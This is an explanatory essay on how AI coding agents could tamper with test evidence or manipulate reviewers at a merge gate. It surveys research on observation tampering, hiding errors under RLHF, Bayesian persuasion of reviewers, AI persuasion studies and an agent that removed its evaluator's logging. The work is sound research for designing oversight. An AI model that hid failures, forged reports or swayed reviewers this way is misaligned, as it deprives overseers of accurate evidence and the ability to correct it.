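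Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. This doesn't help much with a gate, since an agent that values only knowledge has no particular reason to fix the billing software. They also present their results as "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems. The behaviour of three of the four agents depends on a box that gives them complete control over their inputs, whereas real agents usually control only parts of a channel.

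### Shared and separate observations

Some of these agents lose more information than others when they falsify their observations. The reinforcement-learning agent can set its reward to 1 and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it stays informed about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the observations themselves, so they lose that information.

In the second half of the paper, the environment can rewrite the agent's code, so the goal-seeking agent may need accurate observations to survive. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal honestly or to reach a safe state first, perhaps by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and use the box there.

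A coding agent that shares its log with the gate also has a reason to keep the log accurate, because corrupting it would deprive the agent of information. It loses that reason if it and the gate have separate observations. Even with a shared log, the reason lasts only while the agent needs the information. Just before its final submission, the agent may have nothing left to repair and can corrupt the log without hurting itself. The need for information also doesn't prevent tampering in the fake-diamond gridworld, because the agent can still find the goal area after covering its own view.

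*REALab* is a simulated 3D environment that physically models separate observations. It stores information in "registers", usually pairs of blocks whose distance apart along one axis represents a number. A meter measures some quantity in the simulation, such as the number of apples collected, and writes it to a register. The feedback provider, which acts as the gate, can read this register. The agent can't read it directly but can push the blocks around like any other objects.

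Suppose the correct reading is 3, with the base block at position 0 and the second block at position 3. If the agent pushes the second block to position 8, the reading becomes 8 until the meter next writes to the register and puts the block back. If the agent moves the base block to −5, the reading also becomes 8, but the error is permanent because the meter keeps placing the second block relative to the base block's original position. Every later reading is 5 too high. Moving the base block is like editing the code that writes all the test reports, rather than editing one finished report. The agent loses no information in either case, because it had no access to the reading.

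Kumar and colleagues let the feedback provider read more than the agent because a supervisor often knows things that the agent doesn't. Hidden tests are also kept from the agent, since they would lose much of their value if it could study them. Designers therefore have good reasons to keep the gate's evidence separate from the agent's. But the agent then no longer needs the gate's evidence to be accurate, so designers have to protect that evidence by other means.

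### When an assistant with the right aims interferes

In the cases so far, the agent has gained from false evidence at the designer's expense. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) asks whether an assistant that shared the human's goals would ever restrict what she can observe. In an assistance game, a human and an AI assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows her preferences, so the assistant has to learn them. In the partially observable version, each may also see only part of the world.

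They define an action as interfering if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if somebody could produce the second from the first without knowing the state of the world, but could not produce the first from the second in this way. For example, a full log is more informative than one without warnings, because anyone can delete the warnings but nobody can restore them from the shorter log.

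Interference in this sense, unlike tampering, doesn't depend on an intended range. An agent that swapped "pass" and "fail" in every report would be tampering but not interfering, because a reader who knew about the swap would find the reports as informative as before. Hiding a Linux version number that the human has already seen can count as interference even though she loses no information. Emmons and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and regard it as minor for their results.

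They prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere if the human plays optimally. In one example, a software installation succeeds half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment that gains 1 if the installation succeeded and loses 2 if it failed. With logging off, running the experiment yields −0.5 on average, so the human should skip it and get 0. The best assistant turns logging on, which shows the human whether the installation failed. She can then run the experiment only after a success, which raises the average to 0.5.

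#### Private knowledge

The result changes if the assistant knows something it can't tell her. In another example, the human asks for a list of ten versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics processors. She can see which versions are available but not which are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible but can only remove versions from the list. If it removes exactly the incompatible ones, whatever she picks will work. Every optimal solution of this game requires the assistant to interfere with what she sees, even though she takes the list at face value.

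A shortened list is less informative than a full one if we judge that action alone. But if the human knows that the assistant always removes exactly the incompatible versions, the shortened list also tells her that the remaining versions are compatible. Emmons and colleagues prove that if we judge the assistant's whole policy in this way, there is always an optimal solution that avoids interference. They prove this by replacing an interfering policy with a more informative one and having the human ignore the extra information, so that she acts as she would have before. They call the behavior interference rather than deception because a human who knows the policy can keep her beliefs calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

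The assistant also has no need to hide versions if it can message the human without limit or penalty, because it can just tell her which ones work. Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

#### Learning what the human wants

In the compute-node example, the human has information the assistant lacks, and the assistant shows her something false to get it. She is choosing between two nodes (computers in a cluster) for a job. She cares a lot about whether a node is optimised for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether the CPUs are made by Intel or AMD. Both nodes are CPU nodes, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. If the assistant makes one look like a GPU node, her choice reveals the stronger preference, which the assistant needs when it later schedules a job for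 her.

The right node is worth 1 for the first job and 10 for the later one. Suppose the assistant initially considers each preference equally likely. With a truthful display, she gets her favourite CPU node and the assistant guesses correctly half the time on the later job, for an average total of 1 + 5 = 6. With the false display, she gets her favourite CPU node only half the time, but the assistant always chooses correctly on the later job, for an average total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

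Letting only the assistant send messages doesn't remove the need to interfere, because the human may still choose the node she likes best and reveal nothing about whether she prefers GPUs. Letting both of them send messages does remove it. The human could also use her choice as a code, with the first node meaning "I prefer GPUs", and this works as well as the false display. But they would have to agree on the code beforehand, and she would sometimes have to give up the node she wanted.

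The assistant could instead ask her, and one question would be enough in this example. Emmons and colleagues argue that repeated questions become a burden when an assistant has many decisions to make. The reward also covers only which nodes she gets. If seeing a false display harmed her by more than 4.5 in these units, the truthful display would be better, and an assistant that really shared her goals would have to take that harm into account.

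#### Human error

An assistant may also interfere because people make mistakes. Emmons and colleagues model a human who usually picks the better option but errs more often when the options are close in value, a pattern called Boltzmann rationality. She chooses between two flags for a command. One is worth 0 and the other is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual shows which flag is better and by how much, while a short summary gives only the better flag. Her choices are worth about 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary. When the manual shows a difference of only 1, she chooses wrongly about 27% of the time. With the summary, she expects a difference of 4 and chooses wrongly about 2% of the time.

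This gain is less than 2% and comes entirely from how the model makes errors depend on the stakes. The calculation leaves out the effort of reading a long manual. For a human who chooses almost at random, the manual does better.

They also simulated a choice among five products, in which the human and the assistant each knew part of what a product was worth and the assistant could hide products. When the assistant had no private information, each further product it hid lowered the average payoff. When it had more private information, hiding more products became worthwhile, up to the point where hiding them lost too much of what the human knew. When the human chose nearly at random, the assistant's best policy was to hide four of the five products, which made the choice for her. The simulation used a formula to model the human, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't measure how people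 behave.

### Interference as evidence of bad aims

An assistant with exactly the human's goals may still hide information from her or show her something false, so interference alone doesn't prove that an agent has bad aims. Tampering doesn't prove it either, since an agent can delete a log by accident or misjudge what it may edit. An agent with bad aims may also leave the channel untouched, because it had no opportunity to tamper or because it found a flaw in the rule that made tampering unnecessary.

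How much suspicion interference deserves depends largely on what else the agent could have done. A coding agent usually submits an explanation with its work, so if it thinks a failing test is misleading, it can say why and leave the failure in the report. This is close to the condition under which an assistant has no need to hide what it knows. An agent that silently deletes the failure is therefore much harder to excuse than the assistant that could communicate only by shortening a list, even if it meant to save the reviewer time, because a one-sentence explanation would have been enough.

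The assistance-game results also depend on the agent having the same reward as the human. An agent trained for approval has a different reward, and can gain from a clean report on broken software. The games show that an agent can interfere for innocent reasons, but not how often real agents do.

A designer can forbid undisclosed interference without settling whether the agent's motives are good. Even an agent that hides a failing test with good intentions has replaced the reviewer's judgement with its own, and if it is wrong about the test, she can't notice. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference. For the billing company, this could be a short report that lists the results the agent left out and links to the full log, stored where the agent can't edit it.

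## Reviewer manipulation, or changing how a person judges

An agent can leave every log intact and still get a bad change approved by influencing the person who reads them. The causal diagram doesn't distinguish explanation from flattery or pressure, so telling them apart requires a definition of manipulation.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes four features that existing definitions of manipulation draw on, and finds problems with each. It doesn't settle on a single definition.

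A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. This alone can't separate manipulation from good service. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a recommender system that receives a reward of 1 whenever a user watches what it offers. She watches anything that matches her taste and anything addictive, so the system receives the same reward by learning her taste as by always serving addictive content. An incentive isn't strictly necessary for manipulation either, since a language model can pick up manipulative phrasing by imitating its training text.

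Intent separates influence that serves an objective from influence that happens by accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but note that there is no agreed way to measure this. Ward and colleagues propose a more exact test. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good for it, provided that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car too. He intends to collect the money, because he would leave the garage alone if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. Ward and colleagues prove that the graphical conditions for intention are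 the same as those for an instrumental control incentive.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. In their view, someone who knows about the influence is persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from the user.

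*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) raises the usual counterexample, the guilt trip. The target may see what is going on and give in anyway. This isn't coercion on the definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, because a guilt trip works on the target's judgement and leaves her options open, whereas a coercer leaves her judgement intact but gives her only one acceptable option.

Judging whether an action harmed someone requires a baseline for comparison. One definition counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. But it is often unclear what would have happened otherwise, and people disagree about which changes in belief are for the worse. Some authors avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that a program that orders maths exercises so that students learn more would then count as manipulative.

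### Deception in a causal game

Ward, Everitt and colleagues gave a narrower and more exact definition in a 2023 paper on AI deception. It uses causal games, which extend causal influence diagrams to several agents. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it as follows. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
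- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

Here, an agent "believes" φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

Their example is a war game. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. The sender defends or retreats, and the target sees this choice before deciding whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak sender. The sender gets a payoff of 2 for avoiding an attack, and 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak.

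In equilibrium the sender always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. A weak sender gets 2 by defending and would get 1 by retreating, because the retreat would bring an attack. If the target were certain not to attack, the weak sender would retreat and get 3, so it defends to prevent the attack. The target acts as though the sender were strong, but it would attack if it knew the sender was weak. All three conditions hold, so the weak sender deceives the target. The target is playing as well as it can, since nine in ten senders are strong.

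The definition doesn't require covertness or harm, but it does require a false belief, so Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Their example of manipulation by true statements is telling someone about recent plane crashes to keep her from boarding a flight.

### Four cases at the merge gate

Suppose a refund test failed, and the agent attaches the full log but writes a cover note that describes eleven passing invoice tests and doesn't mention refunds. The reviewer reads only the note and approves. If refunds are broken and the agent doesn't believe they work, this is deception by the causal-game definition, even though every sentence in the note is true. If the failure was a glitch and refunds work, she has no false belief about refunds. She may still have one about the tests, provided that learning of a failure would have changed her verdict. Whether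 the note deceives her therefore depends on which proposition we ask about. The influence is less covert if she knows the note is the agent's case for approval than if she takes it for a neutral summary.

The definition of deception covers some flattery but misses the most effective kind. Suppose the agent praises the reviewer's careful work, and she then goes easier on its next change, which is faulty. If she would have rejected the change had she known about the fault, she counts as deceived about the change, even though the praise was about something else. But if she is so charmed that she would approve a change she knew was faulty, the truth wouldn't affect her verdict, so under the definition she doesn't believe the change is sound and hasn't been deceived. The broader account fits this case better because incentive, intent and harm are all present, though covertness is doubtful, since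 people often recognise flattery and enjoy it anyway.

An agent might also tire the reviewer with thirty trivial requests before sending a faulty one. She can see the requests but not their purpose. Under the test for intent, her fatigue is a side effect, like Alice's car, if the agent needed those thirty changes for its work and would have sent them whatever their effect on her. If it would have skipped them had she already been tired, it sent them to tire her. The causal-game definition covers this only when the last change is faulty. If that change is sound, she has no false belief about it, even though the agent wore her down on purpose and her next review will be worse.

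Finally, suppose the agent gives a correct proof that its change is safe when many payments arrive at once. The reviewer can't follow the proof but approves the change because the proof looks expert. On either account, nothing is wrong, because the agent believes its conclusion, the conclusion is true, the reviewer knows the agent is trying to convince her, and nobody is harmed. But she would also have approved an equally expert-looking proof with a mistake in it, so her approval isn't evidence that the change is safe. The weakness is in the gate, which lets an argument nobody has checked count toward approval.

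For a gate, a useful test is whether the same influence would have swayed the reviewer just as much if the change had been faulty. Praise, fatigue and an uncheckable proof would have, but a demonstration that she can run herself, and that would fail on faulty code, would not. The test doesn't depend on whether the agent is to blame, so it catches the honest agent's proof as well as the flattery. It misses some cases, because an agent can also steer a reviewer with evidence that really does depend on the facts.

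### Steering a rational reviewer without lying

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the result honestly to a judge. The paper's numbers also apply to a merge gate. Suppose 30% of proposed changes are sound, and the reviewer approves a change if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be sound. She would reject every change without a test and approve 30 in 100 with a perfect one.

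Now let the agent choose the test before it knows whether its change is sound. The reviewer knows which test the agent chose and sees the true result. The agent's best choice is a test that every sound change and three in seven faulty changes pass. Of 100 changes, all 30 sound ones pass and so do 30 of the 70 faulty ones. A change that passes is 50% likely to be sound, and the reviewer approves all 60. She can't do better than approve, even though she knows that 70% of changes are faulty and that the agent picked the test to get as many approvals as possible.

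Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The agent gets the most out of that constraint. A change that fails is certainly faulty, so no sound change goes to waste, and a change that passes is only just good enough to approve. (The model assumes that she approves when the two options are equally good. If she needed slightly more than 50%, the agent would let slightly fewer faulty changes pass.)

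The test does not make the reviewer more accurate. Without it, she rejects every change and is right about 70 in 100. With it, she correctly approves 30 sound changes and correctly rejects 40 faulty ones, which is again 70. Whether the agent has harmed her depends on the baseline. She does as well as she would with no test, but worse than she would with a perfect test, which would make her right every time. The agent also influences her openly.

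A stricter rule changes the agent's best choice. If the reviewer approves only changes that are at least 90% likely to be sound, at least 90% of the approved changes must be sound. With only 30 sound changes in 100, the agent can get at most 30/0.9, or about 33, approved. To reach that number, it must choose a test that lets through only about three faulty changes. The company has to fix this rule in advance, because a reviewer would rather approve a change that is 60% likely to be sound. The rule also fails if no test that good exists, since the gate then rejects every change.

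### Why commitment matters

The key assumption is that the agent can't distort or hide the test result. Economists call this commitment, and it helps the agent. If the agent could report a pass whatever happened, the reviewer would learn nothing from a pass, her belief would stay at 30%, and she would reject everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences and starting beliefs. So the agent can get at most 60% of changes approved by a reviewer who reasons perfectly. A reviewer who takes forged reports at face value might approve every change.

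*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) justifies commitment differently for different applications. Prosecutors have a legal duty to disclose evidence that favours the accused, and schools publish their grading policies. At a merge gate, the justification is secure infrastructure. If the company runs the tests on its own machines and sends the results straight to the reviewer, the agent can't forge a pass. But if the agent still chooses the tests, this setup also makes the results of a lenient test believable, so protecting the results only partly protects the evidence.

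Commitment can also be partial. In *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, a central bank sometimes publishes its official report and sometimes a message chosen by a political leader, and the firm that reads it can't tell which it has received. Suppose the agent can likewise replace some fraction of test reports with a pass, whether or not the change is sound. With the numbers above, it can still get 60 changes in 100 approved if that fraction is at most three sevenths, but it has to choose a stricter test to make up for the forgeries. At three sevenths, the test has to be perfect. Above three sevenths, no test can make a pass convincing, so the reviewer approves nothing.

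### Treating silence as bad news

A different line of economic theory is more encouraging for reviewers. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied senders who cannot lie but can withhold information. If the receiver is sceptical enough, such a sender may end up revealing everything.

Suppose a thorough test gives each change a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely. The agent knows its score and can show it or stay silent, but can't fake it. The higher the reviewer thinks the score is, the more freedom she gives the agent. If she assumed that silent agents scored 50 on average, every agent above 50 would show its score. The silent ones would then average 25, so every agent above 25 would show its score too. This continues until every agent above 0 has a reason to show its score. Economists call this unravelling. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom,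 2008) discusses such games between sellers and buyers, and *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) identifies conditions for the classic unravelling result.

The argument holds only if the agent can't fake the evidence and can show it without effort or expense. The reviewer also has to know which way the agent wants her to decide, or she can't tell which evidence would hurt the agent's case. She has to know that the agent has the evidence too, because otherwise its silence may mean that it has nothing to show.

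That last condition is easy to break. Suppose 80% of changes are sound, and an agent that has run the refund test knows whether its change is sound. It reports a pass and hides a failure. If the agent runs the test with probability q, then 0.8(1 − q) of all changes are sound but arrive without a result, and 0.2 are faulty and arrive without one. The reviewer should reject changes that arrive without a result only if 0.8(1 − q) is below 0.2, which means q is above 0.75. A reviewer who thinks it 70% likely that the agent ran the test will therefore still approve changes whose failures the agent has hidden. A record of which tests ran, kept where the agent can't edit it, removes the reviewer's uncertainty about whether the test was run.

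When the verdict is only approve or reject, agents can also gain from vague claims. Suppose a change is sound if it scores 70 or more, as 30% of changes do. An agent whose change scores 45 can truthfully claim "at least 40". If every agent whose change scores 40 or more makes this claim, half of those changes are sound, and a reviewer who approves anything with at least a 50% chance of being sound approves them all. That is again 60 changes in 100, this time without any commitment. A sceptical reviewer assumes the lowest score that fits the claim, 40, and rejects. Agents with sound changes then have to show scores of 70 or more, and she approves only those 30. Both readings of the claim are consistent with how agents respond to them, so the company should write the sceptical one into her instructions.

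A fully sceptical reviewer can make the agent reveal what it has found but can't make it look. In one version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's game, the sender publicly chooses a test, sees the result in private, and may then hide some or all of it but can't fake anything. The possible outcomes are the same as before. An agent that has chosen the lenient test will show every pass, the reviewer will treat silence as failure, and 60 changes in 100 will still go through. To do better, the company has to choose the test itself or refuse any change that hasn't gone through a thorough one.

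### Training on the approval of someone who sees only part

So far the verdict has served as permission, but it can also serve as a training signal, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In a simple version, people compare pairs of an AI system's runs, a model learns what they prefer, and training rewards the system according to that model. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what this training favours when the people see only part of what the system did.

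In their model, each run has a true value G, which the human would assign if she saw everything. She sees only a log, so she forms a belief about what might have produced it and judges the run by its expected value under that belief. This is the run's apparent value, G_obs. A policy's true value J and apparent value J_obs are the averages of G and G_obs over the runs it produces. Standard RLHF assumes she sees everything, so it ends up maximising J_obs instead of J.

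She can be wrong in either direction. Her overestimation error on a run, E⁺, is G_obs − G if that is positive and zero otherwise. Her underestimation error, E⁻, is G − G_obs if that is positive and zero otherwise. Lang and colleagues use the averages of these errors to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher average E⁺ and a higher J_obs than the reference. It looks better partly because she overrates it more.
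- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average E⁻ and a lower J than the reference. It corrects her underestimates, but at a cost that makes the outcome worse.

They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser. Fifteen minutes would be enough to report last week's work, but the student spends the whole hour on it. The adviser learns more about the work, but the two of them never discuss what to do next.

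Their main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation. In that case, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a policy that is best by J but not by J_obs.

The result holds because, for any policy, J_obs − J equals the average E⁺ minus the average E⁻. The policy that RLHF selects has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best policy, so this difference must be larger for it. Either its average E⁺ is higher, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or its average E⁻ is lower, which together with the lower J is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a bound. The evaluation error must favour the selected policy by at least as much as its true value falls short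 of the best policy's.

The result doesn't depend on what the system intends. Lang and colleagues use an earlier definition of deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. Training can select a policy that meets this definition whether or not anything in the system resembles a plan to deceive. This makes the definition easier to apply than the causal-game definition, but less informative about what the system would do in other situations.

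### The software-installation example

An agent is asked to install graphics drivers and then Nvidia's CUDA software, and the human sees only a log. The agent can stop after the drivers, try CUDA with normal logging, or try it with errors suppressed. Installing the drivers earns a reward of 1, and a successful CUDA installation adds 10. A failed one subtracts 5, or 5 + r if the agent suppressed the error message.

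If the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, either the agent stopped there or a CUDA installation failed and the agent hid the error. Let h be the probability she gives to a hidden failure. The run then looks worth 1 − h(5 + r) to her, while an openly logged failure is worth −4. So hiding a failure pays whenever

h < 5/(5 + r).

When r = 1, hiding stops being worthwhile only if she is more than 83% sure that an empty space in the log conceals a failure. When r = 0, hiding is worthwhile even if she is nearly certain. The table gives the values for r = 1 and a CUDA installation that succeeds half the time.

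| After installing the drivers | True value | Apparent value, h = 0.5 | Apparent value, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

At h = 0.5, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. At h = 0.9, it selects the honest policy, much as one would expect from the disclosure argument.

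But a reviewer's scepticism can also lead to overjustification, where the agent makes a worse choice to show that it isn't hiding anything. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten. The best choice is then to stop, which has a true value of 1, but a reviewer with h = 0.9 suspects a hidden failure and values stopping at −4.4. She correctly values trying CUDA with full logging at −2.5, so RLHF selects that, even though the attempt will probably fail.

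In a companion example, no level of scepticism from the reviewer gives the right result. The agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation writes nothing to the log. Success has a payoff of 5 and failure a payoff of -1. A verbose option proves the success but produces a long log, which reduces the payoff for success to 4. With an even chance of success, a quiet installation is worth 2 on average, a verbose one 1.5, and skipping the job 0. If the reviewer thinks a silent log is more than 30% likely to mean success, RLHF selects skipping the job and getting credit for it anyway. If she thinks success is less likely than that, RLHF selects the verbose installation. It never selects the quiet one, because skipping produces the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure.

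Lang and colleagues also trained small policies on the choices of a simulated human. The policies' behaviour switched where the theory predicted in every CUDA case and in all but four of the NumPy cases. These results test the mathematics but not how people judge. Later experiments with real evaluators have found related behaviour in language models. The theory also idealizes the reviewer in some ways. She makes no systematic errors beyond those her beliefs produce, and she carries no fatigue or mood from one comparison to the next. Her observations depend only on the state of the system, so the agent can't talk to her directly. The theory therefore excludes flattery and floods of requests, and covers only failures that arise through the evidence she sees.

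### Correcting for what the reviewer believes

If developers knew what the reviewer believes on seeing each log, they could try to infer what she really values from her choices. Lang and colleagues prove that her choices would then determine the true value of every run up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best, and a change drawn from a set they call the ambiguity. This set contains every change to the rewards whose effects average out to zero, under her beliefs, for every log she might see.

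The NumPy example has no ambiguity, so her choices determine her values completely. Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Her choices therefore reveal only a weighted average of how much she values those two outcomes. A learner could assign a huge value to succeeding with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value to succeeding without suppressing them, and still predict every choice she makes. A policy trained on those values would hide errors even though the developers had modelled her beliefs correctly.

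They tried the correction in four settings where ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy, and it succeeded in three. They attribute the remaining failure to ambiguity and one of the three successes to luck, since the theory predicted ambiguity there too. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about her beliefs cause only small mistakes about her values. This matters because any model of a real person's beliefs will be approximate.

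Even an approximate model of a reviewer's beliefs is hard to build, because reviewers' beliefs differ and nobody who reads a thousand-line log forms a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling people's expectations about the few features that matter to them, or learning a model of their beliefs from data. Li and colleagues object that existing methods of this kind need someone to specify the possible beliefs by hand, which doesn't work for agents that use open-ended language. Another option is to let the reviewer ask the agent about what she couldn't see, but that helps only if the agent answers truthfully, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that.

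In the installation examples, improving the evidence would be simpler than improving the model of the reviewer. If every attempted installation left a line in the log that the agent couldn't suppress, a reviewer who saw only the drivers in the log would know that the agent hadn't tried to install anything else.

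## Whether capable agents will do it: the argument and the evidence

An agent may stand to gain from a false report or a misled reviewer and still never act on it. The argument that capable agents will act on it has four premises:

1. The agent's objective depends on the verdict.
2. The agent can affect the evidence channel or the reviewer.
3. Doing so costs the agent less than honest work.
4. Training yields behaviour that exploits such a path.

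All four can hold even if nobody built the agent to deceive, but any one of them can also fail on its own. A very persuasive agent is no danger to a gate if the verdict makes no difference to the agent, and an agent that badly needs approval can do little if it can't reach the logs or the reviewer.

### How the verdict comes to matter to the agent

Approval is an agent's reward if developers train it on approval, and part of its task if a user tells it to get a change merged. An agent may also need somebody's approval to reach another goal, as a builder needs a permit.

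The best-known objection is that training need not produce an agent that plans for reward. Reward makes whatever the model just did more likely, but the model doesn't have to represent reward or aim at it. A coding agent trained on clean test reports might end up aiming at working software, at tidy reports, or at nothing definite enough to call a goal. The thought experiment by Cohen and colleagues, in which an agent covers a camera to find out which number its reward follows, assumes that the agent plans for reward.

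The objection is correct that knowing the reward doesn't tell us what a trained model aims at, but the argument doesn't depend on knowing that. If the billing agent occasionally edits a failing test during training and wins approval each time, it will make such edits more often, even if nothing in the agent represents approval. The company then has an agent with a habit of editing tests, which is a problem whatever the agent aims at.

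Whether the agent has a habit or a goal still matters for predicting what it will do next. A habit of editing tests may not carry over to a gate that reads camera images, whereas an agent that aims at approval would look for ways to influence the new gate. A few tampered test files could result from either a habit or a goal.

The objection also doesn't apply when approval is the task or a step towards completing it. If someone asks an agent that follows instructions well to pass a check, it will adopt that goal, whatever reward its developers used.

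### Whether an agent can sway a person

Many current agents can reach the evidence channel. The *Darwin Godel Machine* agent removed the logging its evaluator relied on, and *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* flagged tampering edits in all five systems it examined. It is less clear that an agent can sway a competent person.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with skilled, strongly motivated human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the average shift in agreement with that of people who had chatted with a model about something non-political.

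| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For coaching, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coached debaters improved by about one point, which could be chance. The last row uses the AI's results from the coached debaters' own study. Measured within each study, coaching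 narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders in the first two studies exceeded the AI average.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims was almost unrelated to whether they thought their partner had made things up. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together,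 we can't tell from it which of them matters most.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

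Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading does little to protect a merge gate, because the reviewer decides at the time and a change she approves stays in. It matters more for slow influence, such as an agent's efforts to gain her trust over many months.

Giving an opinion on policy is very different from reviewing code, though, because no test settles whether a policy proposal is right and the participants bore no responsibility for their answers. The researchers had also told the AI to persuade, so the experiments measure what models can do, not whether an agent would try without being asked. Knowing the subject gave some protection, as the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

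### When the reviewer is a model

The text a reviewing model reads can contain pressure as well as evidence. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested whether pressure alone changes a model's professional judgement. In each of twelve combinations of model and amount of reasoning, the model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a balance, such as how much a manufacturer should set aside for customers who won't pay. In one case, the manufacturer had recorded $850,000, while the audit team expected $1.9 to $2.0 million.

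The model then received a message saying that someone considered its estimate too high or too low. The message included no argument or new documents. The challenger was the partner in charge of the audit, a colleague of equal rank, a reviewer from another audit firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO). The analysis covers 9,050 follow-up messages, including neutral requests to confirm the estimate.

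The partner's message moved estimates significantly more than a neutral request did in nine of the twelve settings, and the colleague's and the outside reviewer's each did so in seven. The CFO had much less success when pushing towards the client's own figure. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never gave way to that push in any setting, though the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 did in about a third of trials. Wang concludes that the models distinguish challengers who have a stake in the outcome from those who don't.

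A hint about the associate's career, such as a possible job with the client, never made a model more compliant. Compared with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, it reduced movement towards the challenger's position by 5.8% of the gap between the client's figure and the audit team's. The models' responses also mentioned a threat to their independence far more often. But both career hints included praise for the model's work, and in a separate check praise alone made models less compliant. In several settings, the hint's effect can't be separated from that of the praise.

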